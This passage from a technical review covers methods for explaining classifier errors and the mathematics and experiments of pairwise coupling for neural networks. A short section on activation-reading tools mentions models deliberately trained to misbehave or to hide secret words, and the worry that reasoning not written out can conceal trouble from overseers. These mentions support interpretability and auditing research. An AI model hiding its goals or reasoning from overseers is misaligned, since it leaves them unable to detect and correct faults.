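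The test still improves on explaining a single error, because an explanation that only has to fit one error is hard to refute. An explanation of a class of errors predicts what will happen in other cases, so anyone can count how often it is right. For example, the base network of Šuch and colleagues mistook 91 shirts for t-shirts. If lengthening the sleeves corrected the answer for one picture and for 60 of the other 90, the developer should look into sleeves. If it corrected only two of the others, sleeves were probably not the main problem.

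The counterfactual method also found a possible fault that nobody had planted. Its explanation for a memory leak included a type of memory allocation that leaks need not involve. Ates and colleagues suspected, but did not check, that their training data came from machines with unusually tidy memory, probably because all their test programs were short.

Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues (2025), in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, start from the class of errors. When a detector flags a doubtful prediction, their system retrieves past errors that had similar values inside the network. For a handwritten 9 that a network had read as a 5, it displayed five training images that the network had made the same mistake of reading as a 5. A developer might notice something the images have in common. Johnsen and colleagues say this generates hypotheses but doesn't test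 them, which seems right.

### Translating the internal activity of large models

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question also selects from a fixed list, and an investigator may want to know why it selected the wrong option. The model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that translates these numbers into English. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction.

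This procedure doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so the tool could do well by repeating the text the model was reading. This is a real risk because both copies first learn from summaries of that text, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains. But the descriptions contain more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without ever saying it. All three received the same text, but the tool gave a different answer for each.

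Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tried the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents with access to the tool investigated the model better than agents using the baseline methods.

The most relevant experiment for explaining errors is in Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They showed a small language model 30 questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced the model. Another language model then judged, from the tool's description of the first model's activations, whether the square had influenced the answer.

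Performance on this task stopped improving early in training, and changes to the tool that helped with most other tasks did not help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study in which several tools of this kind were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. If they are right, this is a serious limitation, because naming the cause of an error means saying that the error would not have happened without it. Bazzani and Mossing also acknowledge that the descriptions often contain false claims, which makes them hard to rely on. Extra training that penalised false claims made the descriptions more accurate, but too much of it made them vague.

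In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team explains that it has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reason Lindsey gives for Anthropic's change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss signs of trouble. The team therefore sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations.

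### How much a planted fault can prove

A planted fault is most informative when a method misses it. Guided Backpropagation drew the same map for a scrambled network as for a trained one, which is enough to show that it can't be used to find what a network has learned. Finding a planted fault proves less, because experimenters choose faults that they can create and measure, and these tend to be strong and simple. In the 2022 study, the mark had to override the network's original answer more than 85 per cent of the time. A real network may rely slightly on dozens of irrelevant cues, none of which decides many predictions alone. Nobody knows how many real faults resemble the planted ones, so we cannot use the detection rate for planted faults to estimate how many real ones a method would miss.

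An investigator who already suspects a fault may not need an explanation method. If they suspect that the hospital tag is causing errors, they can paste it onto other X-rays and count how many answers change. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to confirm that their networks were faulty, and it gives more direct evidence than a heatmap. Explanation methods would be most valuable for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of, but the evidence for them is weakest in that use.

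A fairer test would have one team plant the faults and another look for them without knowing what they are, or whether there are any. Investigations of deliberately misaligned models come close to this. The test would still only cover faults the first team could imagine.

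## The mathematics of combining two-class predictions

Šuch and colleagues used pairwise coupling to try to achieve every sense of explicability except the post-hoc one. Pairwise coupling merges the outputs of two-class networks into one posterior. Several coupling rules exist, and they can give different predictions from the same outputs.

### From a posterior to a table of pairs

Suppose that a classifier with three classes gives a picture the posterior 0.30 for t-shirt, 0.60 for shirt and 0.10 for coat. For any two classes $i$ and $j$, the IIA restriction is

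$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

This is the probability of class $i$ when only $i$ and $j$ are possible. For t-shirt against shirt it is 0.30/0.90, or 0.333. The same calculation for every pair fills a table called the pairwise likelihood matrix:

| Probability of the row class against the column class | T-shirt | Shirt | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 0 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| Shirt | 0.667 | 0 | 0.857 |
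| Coat | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0 |

The diagonal entries are zero by convention. Every other entry and its mirror image across the diagonal add up to 1, so a matrix for $c$ classes has $c(c-1)/2$ entries that can vary freely.

A single column is enough to get the posterior back. Dividing an entry by its mirror image gives the ratio of the two original probabilities, because the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{r_{ij}}{r_{ji}} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

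In the coat column, the ratio is 0.750/0.250 = 3 for t-shirt and 0.857/0.143 = 6 for shirt, and the coat's ratio to itself is 1. The three ratios add up to 10, and dividing each by 10 gives back 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The other two columns give the same result. The method works whenever no probability is zero, and softmax never produces a zero.

Zeng and Zhang (2022), in *Linear Algorithms for Robust and Scalable Nonparametric Multiclass Probability Estimation*, use this fact to train fewer classifiers. One column involves only $c-1$ pairs, so a system for ten classes needs nine two-class classifiers instead of 45. Any column works in theory, but the choice affects accuracy because the formula divides by numbers that may be close to zero, which magnifies small errors in them. Zeng and Zhang recommend the column of the largest class, or of a class that is not too far from any of the others.

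The algebra is simpler with log-odds, written $\ell_{ij} = \ln(r_{ij}/r_{ji})$. A log-odds of zero means that the two classes are equally probable, and a positive value means that class $i$ is more probable. For a softmax network with raw scores $z_i$,

$$\ell_{ij} = \ln\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_j}} = z_i - z_j$$

It follows that $\ell_{ij} + \ell_{jk} = \ell_{ik}$ for any three classes. If a network makes shirt twice as probable as t-shirt and t-shirt three times as probable as coat, it must make shirt six times as probable as coat.

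The Bradley-Terry manifold is the set of all matrices with this property, which are exactly the matrices that a single posterior could have produced. It is named after the model Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for comparing two items at a time. A single softmax network's matrix always lies on the manifold, even when its prediction is wrong. Pairs can contradict each other only when at least two separately trained parts contribute to the matrix.

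With ten classes, such contradictions are nearly unavoidable. The posterior has nine free values, since the tenth follows from the rest, but the matrix has 45. The manifold is therefore a nine-dimensional surface in a 45-dimensional space, and the outputs of 45 separately trained networks will almost never lie on it.

### When the pairs contradict each other

In *Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, Hastie and Tibshirani (1998) use two-class classifiers because they tend to be easier to train, with only one boundary to find. But the probabilities from these classifiers can conflict. In their three-class example, class 1 has probability 0.9 against class 2, class 2 has 0.7 against class 3, and class 3 has 0.6 against class 1. No posterior over the three classes agrees with all three numbers. An older rule, which chooses the class that wins the most comparisons, fails here because each class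 wins one.

Hastie and Tibshirani instead look for the posterior whose own pairwise probabilities are closest to the given ones. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. This gives 0.47, 0.25 and 0.28. Class 1 gets the highest probability because its win over class 2 is the most decisive of the three pairwise results.

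The same difficulty appears when a developer repairs an ordinary network by adding one specialist. Suppose that the specialist for t-shirts and shirts gives t-shirt a probability of 0.80 for the picture above, where the base network's restriction was 0.333. The developer puts 0.80 and 0.20 into the matrix and leaves the other entries alone. The three columns now lead to three different posteriors:

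| Column used | T-shirt | Shirt | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Shirt | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Coat | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The coat column returns the original posterior because it does not contain the specialist's answer. A pairwise coupling rule has to reconcile the three columns. Šuch and colleagues compared two rules that both return the original posterior whenever the matrix is consistent, meaning that it lies on the manifold. This requirement is weak because it determines the answer only for consistent matrices, and infinitely many rules satisfy it.

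### The Wu-Lin-Weng method

Wu, Lin and Weng (2004), in *Probability Estimates for Multi-class Classification by Pairwise Coupling*, were working mainly with support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary and do not extend naturally to more. They start from the fact that a consistent matrix satisfies $r_{ij}p_j = r_{ji}p_i$ for every pair. When no posterior satisfies all these equations, they choose the one that minimises the sum of the squared differences:

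$$\min_p \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (r_{ij}p_j - r_{ji}p_i)^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Since $r_{ji} = 1 - r_{ij}$, each term can be rewritten as

$$(p_i + p_j)^2 \left(\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j} - r_{ij}\right)^2$$

The first factor is a weight, and the second is the squared error in the pair's probability. An error matters a lot if the two classes have a high combined probability, and hardly at all if both are improbable. So for a picture that is almost certainly a t-shirt or a shirt, the network for those two classes gets the largest weight.

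The sum is quadratic in the probabilities, so setting its derivatives to zero gives ordinary linear equations. For the repaired matrix they are

$$\begin{aligned} 0.1025\,p_T - 0.1600\,p_S - 0.1875\,p_C &= \lambda \\ -0.1600\,p_T + 0.6604\,p_S - 0.1224\,p_C &= \lambda \\ -0.1875\,p_T - 0.1224\,p_S + 1.2972\,p_C &= \lambda \end{aligned}$$

where the unknown $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution is about 0.67 for t-shirt, 0.20 for shirt and 0.13 for coat. The coat has become slightly more probable, although the specialist had no information about coats.

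Wu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if no off-diagonal entry is zero, and that the equations never produce a negative probability. They also argue that voting exaggerates the differences between classes, while the decision rule from Hastie and Tibshirani's method understates them. In one simulation, two classes shared 95 per cent of the probability and many others shared the rest. As the number of classes grew, Hastie and Tibshirani's rule came close to choosing between the two leading classes at random. The Wu-Lin-Weng method became widely used through LIBSVM, a popular library for support vector machines.

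### The Bayes covariant method

Šuch and Barreda (2016), in *Bayes covariant multi-class classification*, work with log-odds instead. In these coordinates, the Bradley-Terry manifold becomes flat, like a plane through the origin, because it consists of all tables of the form $\ell_{ij} = a_i - a_j$. Their rule picks the point on this plane nearest to the given matrix, in the ordinary geometric sense. It therefore minimises

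$$\sum_{i<j} (\ell_{ij} - a_i + a_j)^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \ell_{ij} = (c-1)\,a_i - \sum_{j \neq i} a_j = c\,a_i - \sum_j a_j$$

Adding the same constant to every $a_i$ changes none of the differences, so we may choose the constant that makes the $a_j$ add up to zero. The last term then disappears, which leaves

$$a_i = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j \neq i} \ell_{ij}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j \neq i} \ln\frac{r_{ij}}{r_{ji}}\right)$$

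The rule averages the log-odds in each row, counting the diagonal as zero, then takes exponentials and rescales them to sum to 1. Taking the geometric mean of the posteriors that each column gives on its own, and rescaling it to sum to 1, gives the same result.

In the repaired matrix, each class's value is the cube root of the product of its odds against the other two classes. The product is 4 × 3 = 12 for t-shirt, 1/4 × 6 = 1.5 for shirt, and 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18 for coat. The cube roots are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, so the posterior is exactly 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Coat's probability stays the same only by coincidence, because the repair doubles t-shirt's 0.30 and halves shirt's 0.60, which leaves their sum unchanged.

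The method is named for how it handles changes in class frequency. Suppose coats become three times as common. By Bayes' rule, the odds of coat against every other class should triple. With this method, tripling those odds in the pairwise matrix before combining the pairs gives the same result as combining the pairs first and then adjusting the posterior. Šuch and Barreda had speech recognition in mind, where a language model may revise which sounds to expect after the acoustic classifiers have run. They show that five earlier rules, including those of Hastie and Tibshirani and of Wu and colleagues, lack this property. For three classes, they prove that only their method has both this property and a certain symmetry between the classes. For more than three, they prove that a method with the property exists, but not that it is the only one.

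The two rules can disagree about the winner even without a repair. Hastie and Tibshirani give a four-class example in which class 1 is slightly ahead of each of the others (0.56, 0.51 and 0.60), while class 2 narrowly loses to two classes but has 0.96 against class 3. The Wu-Lin-Weng method gives classes 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.33 and 0.29. The Bayes covariant method gives them 0.26 and 0.43, because the log-odds of 0.96 are much larger than the rest. Which answer is right depends on whether the 0.96 is justified, and the matrix doesn't show that.

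Šuch and Barreda present this sensitivity to extreme values as a strength. In one of their examples, classes 1 and 2 tie at 0.5, but class 1 has probability 0.9999 against class 3, while class 2 has 0.999. The odds against class 3 are therefore ten times better for class 1, which is some evidence for class 1 over class 2. The Bayes covariant method gives 0.68 and 0.32, while the other rules they tried give nearly even splits. On recorded speech, the method detected the start of a vowel sooner than other rules because it drew on several pairs at once. But the result depends on the difference between 0.9999 and 0.999, and few classifiers see enough training examples to estimate such a difference reliably.

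### How far one specialist can move the answer

Under the Bayes covariant method, the final log-odds of t-shirt ($T$) against shirt ($S$) are

$$\ln\frac{p_T}{p_S} = \frac{1}{c}\left(2\,\ell_{TS} + \sum_{k \neq T,S} (\ell_{Tk} - \ell_{Sk})\right)$$

If a developer changes the entry $\ell_{TS}$ by $d$, the final log-odds therefore move by $2d/c$. In the example, the odds in the matrix rose eightfold, from 1/2 to 4, so $d = \ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The final log-odds should move by two thirds of this, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in the odds, and the odds of t-shirt against shirt did rise from 1/2 to 2.

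With ten classes, the same change moves the log-odds by only a fifth of $d$. If the example had seven more classes, each with a probability of one in a million, the base posterior would barely change, but the odds of t-shirt against shirt would rise only from 0.50 to 0.76, and the prediction would still be shirt. The specialist would have to give t-shirt a probability above 0.94 to change the prediction.

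This happens because, when all the other entries come from the base network, every difference $\ell_{Tk} - \ell_{Sk}$ equals the base network's log-odds of t-shirt against shirt. The rule counts this one estimate eight times and the specialist's estimate twice. In a base network with one repair, the eight differences are therefore copies of the estimate that the developer wanted to correct. In a system with 45 specialists, they come from separately trained networks and provide separate evidence, so the same weighting is reasonable.

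The Wu-Lin-Weng method largely avoids this problem because it measures errors in probabilities, not log-odds. The base network gives t-shirt a probability of 0.999997 and shirt 0.999998 against each of the seven improbable classes. In log-odds, that gap equals the base network's entire preference for shirt, but in probability it is negligible. The method still gives t-shirt 0.65 and shirt 0.20 after the seven classes are added. It is therefore the more natural choice for a developer who trusts the specialist, but a bad specialist would do more damage.

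### Clipping very small probabilities

The Bayes covariant method fails when a probability reaches 0 or 1, because the log-odds become infinite. Šuch and colleagues prevent this by clipping the probabilities. They raise any value below 0.001 to 0.001 and lower any value above 0.999 to 0.999, which keeps the log-odds between about −6.9 and 6.9. Šuch and Barreda had earlier suggested removing every class that has almost no chance against some other class (below 0.00001, for example) and combining only the rest.

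Clipping can change the prediction. The table shows the result of each procedure on the ten-class version of the repaired example.

| Procedure | T-shirt | Shirt | Coat | Seven other classes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes covariant, no clipping | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Bayes covariant, clipped at 0.001 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Bayes covariant, seven classes removed | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
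| Wu-Lin-Weng | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Clipping makes t-shirt the winner because it gives t-shirt and shirt the same log-odds, 6.9, against each of the seven improbable classes. Those comparisons no longer favour shirt, so most of the copies of the base network's estimate disappear. But they no longer count against coat either, so its probability more than doubles for no good reason. Clipping the base network's matrix without any repair has a similar effect, changing 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 to about 0.34, 0.42 and 0.24.

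The threshold also removes the behaviour that Šuch and Barreda valued. In their tie example, the threshold lowers 0.9999 to 0.999, so both classes have the same odds against class 3 and the result is again an exact tie. Šuch and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.001 after plotting the accuracy of four models at different thresholds. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so the plots would not reveal the flattened probabilities.

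### A repair moves the matrix off the manifold

Separately trained networks rarely agree exactly, so their matrix usually lies some distance from the manifold. Šuch and colleagues propose using this distance as a signal for sureness explicability. They expect it to be much larger for a picture that belongs to none of the known classes. But a repair also changes the distance, by an amount we can calculate.

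Start with a softmax network, whose matrix lies exactly on the manifold, and change one log-odds entry by $d$. The nearest point on the manifold moves by $2d/c$ in that entry. It also moves by $d/c$, up or down, in each of the $2(c-2)$ entries that compare one of the two classes with a third class. Counting each pair once, the squared length of this movement is

$$\left(\frac{2d}{c}\right)^2 + 2(c-2)\left(\frac{d}{c}\right)^2 = \frac{2d^2}{c}$$

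The matrix itself has moved by $d$. The line from the matrix to its nearest point meets the manifold at a right angle, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the remaining distance:

$$\sqrt{d^2 - \frac{2d^2}{c}} = |d|\sqrt{1 - \frac{2}{c}}$$

In the three-class example, the distance rises from 0 to 1.20. With ten classes, it rises to 1.86, or 89 per cent of $d$. The Wu-Lin-Weng method's own measure of inconsistency, the minimum value of its sum of squares, also rises from 0, reaching about 0.025 in the three-class example.

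A repair therefore raises the distance that is meant to show when the system is unsure. The effect is largest where the specialist and the base network disagree most, which includes the pictures that the developer wanted the repair to correct. If the developer sets the system to decline to answer above a certain distance, it may withhold those corrected answers. For a softmax network with one repaired pair, the distance is just the size of this disagreement multiplied by a constant, so a t-shirt and a dog would receive the same value if the two networks disagreed equally about them.

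The conflict is milder in a system made entirely of specialists, because its matrix is already off the manifold. Let $D$ be the old distance, and let $e$ be the amount by which the old entry exceeded its value at the nearest point on the manifold. After the replacement, the squared distance is

$$D^2 + 2de + d^2\left(1 - \frac{2}{c}\right)$$

The middle term is negative if the new specialist moves the entry towards the value implied by the other networks. A modest correction in that direction reduces the distance, so replacing a network that was inconsistent with the others can improve both the prediction and the signal. A developer could also leave the repaired pair out of the distance calculation. That would work for a system of 45 specialists, but for a repaired softmax network the remaining entries are perfectly consistent, so the signal would always be zero.

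Šuch and colleagues did not run into this problem because they tested the two properties on different systems. They repaired a ten-class softmax network and measured distances in a system built from 45 specialists.

### What a better two-class answer would show

A system has pairwise explicability if its two-class predictions are more accurate than the rescaled multi-class ones. Suppose the multi-class posterior for a picture is exactly right, so that among all pictures that look just like it, 30 per cent are t-shirts, 60 per cent are shirts and 10 per cent are coats. If we then learn only that the picture is not a coat, the correct probability of a t-shirt is 0.30/0.90, by both the definition of conditional probability and the IIA restriction. No two-class specialist that sees the same picture can do better on average.

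Any gain from a specialist therefore measures a defect in the base network. Pairwise explicability is impossible for a perfect classifier and easy to achieve with a poorly trained one. But the absence of a gain does not show that the base network's posterior is right. Accuracy depends only on which of the two classes gets more than half the probability, so a base network that gives 0.51 to a class whose true probability is 0.95 loses no accuracy.

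Šuch and colleagues write that an improvement is impossible in systems that obey the independence of irrelevant alternatives, such as softmax. They are right in that such a system has no second answer, but its only answer may already be the best one. *Pairwise Coupling of Convolutional Neural Networks for the Better Explainability* renames the property "enhanced pairwise explainability" and says these models have it "by design". The design guarantees only a separate two-class answer, and in the experiments with the smallest specialists this answer was less accurate than the rescaled one.

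A physician who wants the specialist's estimate for two classes must take it from the matrix rather than from the final posterior. Once a rule has combined the pairs, the result is an ordinary posterior, and rescaling it to two classes gives another IIA restriction. In the three-class example, the specialist's probability for t-shirt against shirt is 0.80, but rescaling the final posterior gives 0.67 under the Bayes covariant method and 0.77 under Wu-Lin-Weng.

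A result from 2025 shows that classifiers built from pairs are not inherently inferior either. Patrone and Kearsley (2025), in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that the best possible multi-class classifier can be built from two-class classifiers alone. Each must be the best possible for its own pair. They vary the assumed proportions of the two classes and note where the classifier's answer for a given input switches. At that point, the two classes are equally probable, so the proportions reveal how much more typical the input is of one class than of the other. Call this ratio $R_{ik}$, with class $k$ on top. If class $i$ makes up a share $\pi_i$ of the population, its probability is

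$$p_i = \frac{\pi_i}{\sum_k \pi_k R_{ik}}$$

where $R_{ii} = 1$. The system never has to train on all the classes at once. It also does not matter what a network for trousers and bags outputs when the picture shows a shirt, provided that the networks that compare those classes with shirts rule them out completely.

For these probabilities to add up to 1, the ratios must satisfy $R_{ij}R_{jk} = R_{ik}$, which is the condition for lying on the Bradley-Terry manifold. Patrone and Kearsley describe a case that violates it, in which class 1 is far more likely than class 2, class 2 is far more likely than class 3, and classes 1 and 3 are equally likely. If "far more" means a hundred times and the classes are equally common, the formula gives 0.50, 0.01 and 0.01, so almost half the probability is missing. They argue that uncertainty estimates from such a classifier may have no valid meaning. This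 objection is more serious than the ones that coupling rules address, because a rule can always make the probabilities add up to 1 but can't remove the contradiction in the classifiers.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training, in which case the pairs and a single multi-class network would produce the same posterior. In practice, the choice depends on which makes smaller errors with limited data. A two-class specialist has a simpler task, but for ten equally common classes it trains on only a fifth of the pictures, and it cannot learn features that only become useful when other classes are present.

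### The physician's opinion as evidence

The preprint motivates pairwise explicability with a physician who disagrees with the classifier, and it treats the disagreement as narrowing the options to two diseases. In the earlier example, this raised the probability of the first disease, the classifier's choice, from 0.5 to 0.625. That increase is correct if a laboratory test has excluded everything else and has no bearing on which of the two diseases is present. But a physician who suspects the second disease has provided evidence for it, which the calculation leaves out.

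Suppose that such physicians suspect the second disease in 60 per cent of the patients who have it and in 20 per cent of those who have the first. Their suspicion is three times as likely if the second disease is present. It therefore changes the odds of the first disease against the second from 5 : 3 to 5 : 9. The probability of the first disease falls from 0.625 to 0.36, so the second is now more probable. The calculation assumes that, for patients with the same disease, the physician and the network make their errors independently. If both are reading the same blurred scan, the physician's opinion deserves less weight.

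A better specialist does not solve this problem, because its only input is also the scan. Someone would have to measure how often physicians are right when they disagree with the classifier. The Bayes covariant method would make the result simple to use, since multiplying the odds by three has the same effect before or after combining the pairs. Someone would also have to check the specialist's accuracy on the same cases. Developers normally measure it on all test images of the two diseases, but physicians consult the specialist only when they disagree with the classifier, and those cases are probably harder than average.

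## Experiments on training classifiers for two classes at a time

Theory alone cannot determine whether a specialist tells two classes apart better than a ten-class network. Šuch and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST by comparing specialists with the IIA restriction of an ordinary network. *Pairwise Coupling of Convolutional Neural Networks for the Better Explainability* has the same design and accuracy figures, so the two versions count as one experiment.

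### Specialists in three sizes

The base network was an example from Keras, a popular neural network library, that recognises handwritten digits. Šuch and colleagues replaced its dropout layers with batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network in a steady range during training, but did not tune the network further. It has 1,200,650 parameters (its weights and a few other stored numbers).

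The researchers designed nine types of specialist in three sizes. A system of 45 micro specialists has roughly as many parameters as the base network. To make them small enough, they gave all 45 the same first two layers, copied from the base network and frozen. A system of 45 mini specialists is larger but should take about as much arithmetic to train as the base network. A macro specialist is the base network with two outputs instead of ten.

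| Network | Types | Parameters in one network | Parameters in a full system | Training arithmetic (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | F | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1 |
| Micro | a to d | 43,000, including 19,000 shared | 1.1 million | 0.2 |
| Mini | A to D | 134,000 | 6.0 million | 1 |
| Macro | E | 1.2 million | 54 million | 9 |

The last column uses the researchers' rule of thumb, the number of parameters times the number of training pictures. Each specialist trains on 12,000 pictures, a fifth of the full set.

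The four micro types differed from one another in two details, as did the four mini types. In each group, two types used softmax and two used the complementary log-log function, which turns a score into a probability asymmetrically. In each pair, one type trained on labels of exactly 0 and 1, and the other on labels slightly above 0 and slightly below 1, to discourage extreme probabilities. The complementary log-log function gave worse results than softmax, and changing the labels made no noticeable difference.

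The researchers trained every type 32 times for each of the 45 pairs, producing almost 13,000 specialists. Each specialist took some or all of its starting weights from one of the 32 base networks, so the researchers could compare every system with the base network it came from.

### Accuracy on two classes

The experiments measured pairwise accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on test images of two classes, averaged over all 45 pairs. All the mini and macro types did better than the base network's IIA restriction, and all the micro types did worse. By the accuracy definition, only the mini and macro systems therefore had pairwise explicability.

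Size made a visible difference for only six pairs: t-shirt and shirt, pullover and shirt, coat and shirt, dress and shirt, pullover and coat, and dress and coat. These pairs are also difficult for the base network, accounting for 570 of its 798 errors in the confusion matrix described earlier. Most other pairs leave almost nothing to improve; for example, the base network never confused trousers and sneakers.

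The average understates how much a specialist can help where it is needed, because it counts trousers against sneakers as heavily as shirts against t-shirts. Trousers and sneakers are easy to tell apart without a specialist. A physician would consult a specialist only about diseases that are easy to confuse, so accuracy on the hard pairs is the more useful measure. Šuch and colleagues plotted this accuracy but did not quantify the gains.

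The comparison also favours the specialists because they had more training. They started from weights already trained for 12 passes over the training data, then trained for another 12 on their own two classes. They also used batches of 32 pictures instead of 128, so their weights changed more often for the same number of pictures. Some of the gain may come from this extra training and not from concentrating on two classes. Training the base network for another 12 passes with the smaller batches would have separated the two effects, but the researchers report no such test.

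### Accuracy on ten classes

A coupling rule combines the two-class answers into a choice among ten classes, so the accuracy of those answers does not by itself determine the accuracy of the final choice. Šuch and colleagues hoped that coupling might correct some of the micro specialists' mistakes, an effect they call coupling recovery. The table gives average accuracies over the 32 trainings, with the range across types where there are several.

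| System | Wu-Lin-Weng coupling | Bayes covariant coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | 90.1 to 90.4% | 90.3 to 90.9% |
| Mini | 92.1 to 92.4% | 92.3 to 92.6% |
| Macro | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| Base network, no coupling | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Any recovery in the micro systems was too small for them to match the base network. The mini systems came close, and the researchers used paired t-tests to check whether the differences were larger than variation between training runs would explain. With Bayes covariant coupling, types A and B beat the base network (p = 0.0001 or less), but types C and D did not (p = 0.38 and 0.72). With Wu-Lin-Weng coupling, A and B did not beat it either (p = 0.88 and 0.43). C and D had been better than the base network on pairs of classes, but lost that advantage when the pairs were combined.

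The significant gain amounts to about three more correct images in every thousand. The t-test measures variation between training runs, so the gain would probably recur if someone trained the networks again. But all the runs used the same 10,000 test images, so the t-test does not measure how much the gain would vary with different images. The macro systems had a larger advantage, but the researchers report no significance test for it.

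### What the extra accuracy costs

A mini system has five times as many parameters as the base network, and a macro system has 45 times as many. By the rule of thumb, training a mini system takes no more computation than training the base network. But this leaves out training the base network that supplies the starting weights, which doubles the total computation.

The rule is also crude for convolutional networks, which apply each filter weight at many positions in the picture. In the Keras example, the second layer of filters has less than 2 per cent of the weights but does most of the multiplications. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore need very different amounts of computation. Measured training times would have been more convincing. One advantage of the specialists is that developers can train them on separate machines that never need to communicate.

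According to the abstract of *Pairwise Coupling of Convolutional Neural Networks for the Better Explainability*, pairwise systems need "comparable memory and speed requirements" to be practical, and the paper's new architectures address this problem while matching the base network's accuracy and exceeding its pairwise accuracy. No single size of system did all of this. The micro systems used comparable memory but were 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the base network, and they were also worse on pairs. The mini systems met both accuracy claims but used five times the memory. The paper's discussion acknowledges the "failure to obtain better accuracy" with the same number of parameters as the base network.

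The researchers suggest two reasons for this failure. They gave every pair the same number of parameters although some pairs are much harder than others, whereas a ten-class network may use more of its capacity on the hard pairs. A ten-class network may also learn useful features that can't be learned from two classes alone. The first explanation could easily be tested with a system that uses mini specialists for the six hard pairs and micro specialists for the other 39. This system would have about 1.8 million parameters, only 50% more than the base network. If it matched the mini systems, uneven difficulty would be the better explanation.

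The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, averaging the posteriors of several separately trained networks. This often improves accuracy, and the researchers already had 32 base networks. Five of them have about as many parameters as a mini system, and two take about as much training as a mini system and its base network together. If averaging two or five base networks also gave 92.6 per cent accuracy, the mini systems' gain in accuracy would be no reason to train on pairs of classes.

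### One easy dataset

Small greyscale pictures made it practical to repeat the whole experiment 32 times, which is rarely possible with large networks. The experiment is good evidence that specialists can outperform the IIA restriction of this base network, and that their size largely determines whether they do. One such case is enough to refute the claim that a trained network's rescaled posterior is always the best available two-class answer.

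The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often this happens elsewhere. Thirty-two trainings reduce the uncertainty due to random seeds, but they involve only one dataset and one untuned base network. Since a specialist's gain reflects a defect in the base network, better tuning might have reduced that gain. Fashion-MNIST has thousands of examples of each class, in equal numbers, while a hospital may have very few scans of a rare disease. Šuch and colleagues acknowledge that their results are limited in scope and call for tests on practical image-recognition tasks.

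### Pairwise outputs in larger networks

Others have tried pairwise training on larger networks, usually without building a separate network for each pair. *One-vs-One classification for deep neural networks* (Pawara, Okafor and colleagues, 2020) uses one network with an output for every pair of classes. Each output learns to indicate one class or the other, and to stay neutral when the picture shows neither. All the outputs share the earlier layers, so adding classes has little effect on the size of the network until there are thousands of classes.

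They tested two architectures, Inception-V3 and ResNet-50, on three sets of plant pictures and one of monkeys. When they trained the networks from random weights, pairwise outputs did better than softmax on all four datasets, especially with few examples. On five classes of plants with 24 training pictures each, Inception-V3 achieved 77.1 per cent with pairwise outputs and 71.7 per cent with softmax. But when they started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, softmax did best. Pawara and colleagues think this is because the earlier training also used softmax. This limits the practical value of their result, since people usually start from an already trained network when pictures are scarce.

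In *Improving Prediction Accuracy Using Dynamic Information*, a University of Potsdam doctoral thesis, Böken (2023) used the same two architectures on five image datasets. Böken trained each network with softmax, froze everything except the last layer, and then trained a new output for each pair of classes. Starting from ImageNet weights, softmax averaged 98.4 per cent accuracy with Inception-V3 and 97.5 per cent with ResNet-50. Pairwise outputs combined by the Wu-Lin-Weng method averaged 98.2 and 97.2 per cent. On 136,009 pictures of meat from a German processing plant, sorted into 57 products, softmax scored 96.1 and 96.0 per cent, and the pairwise outputs scored 94.7 and 95.4 per cent.

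Another test on the meat pictures resembled the physician's case. Plant workers often know which part of the carcass they are processing, which rules out many products. When Böken restricted the choice to the 23 products from the middle part, softmax was right 97.0 per cent of the time with Inception-V3, and the pairwise outputs 96.6 per cent. With ResNet-50, both were right 96.9 per cent of the time. Narrowing the options gave the pairwise outputs no advantage over softmax, although 23 options are still many more than two.

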